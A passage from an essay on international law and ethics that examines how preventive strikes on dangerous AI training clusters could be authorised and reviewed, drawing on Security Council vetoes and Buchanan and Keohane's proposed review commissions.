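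The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council authorisation, so of the nine nuclear-armed states that Cormier and Hood list, the Council could realistically authorise a strike only on India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. A permanent member might protect any of these four. If the United States and China had both signed the treaty and agreed about a holdout, authorisation would be worth having, but it still would not be a comparison of the two risks. Some members might vote for the strike because they feared extinction, others because they wanted a favour from Washington, and none would have to say how much nuclear danger they thought acceptable.

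### Review before and after a strike

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to hold governments responsible for preventive attacks. A state would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused permission, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies. After the attack, an impartial commission would compare the state's claims with what investigators found. A state whose case proved unfounded would face penalties such as paying compensation. If the commission vindicated the attack, the states that had opposed it would have to share the costs.

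After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors searched the country and found no weapons of mass destruction, so a commission could have reached a clear finding against the invaders. After a strike on a data centre, investigators could check whether the building had held a prohibited cluster and whether the coalition had been honest about the cluster's size. The prospect of an inquiry would discourage invented evidence and careless targeting. But if the cluster was there, the investigators could not tell whether the AI system would have killed everyone. And if the strike had started a nuclear war, there might be no functioning commission and no government able to pay compensation.

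Penalties for being wrong would also punish some reasonable decisions. Suppose a certain kind of training run had a one in ten chance of causing extinction, and destroying it carried very little nuclear risk. Most people would want a coalition to destroy it. Yet in nine cases out of ten, the system would have been harmless, and if a commission could discover this, it would penalise the coalition. Judging the decision by the evidence available at the time would be fairer, but the commission would then need the standard of proof that the law lacks.

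The hearing before the attack would be more useful. Reviewers could make the coalition state how much it expected the strike to reduce the danger from AI, how likely it thought retaliation was, and what evidence would change its mind. They could then put the same questions to experts who had no part in the plan.

A coalition of democracies would be a poor judge of a Chinese or Russian project, however, because Beijing and Moscow would expect it to side with its own members. A public hearing would also warn the host country, which could move its chips or put its missiles on alert. Reviewers could avoid some of these problems by examining the general policy before anyone had chosen a target, but they would then have to estimate the chance that a government would retaliate without knowing which government it would be.
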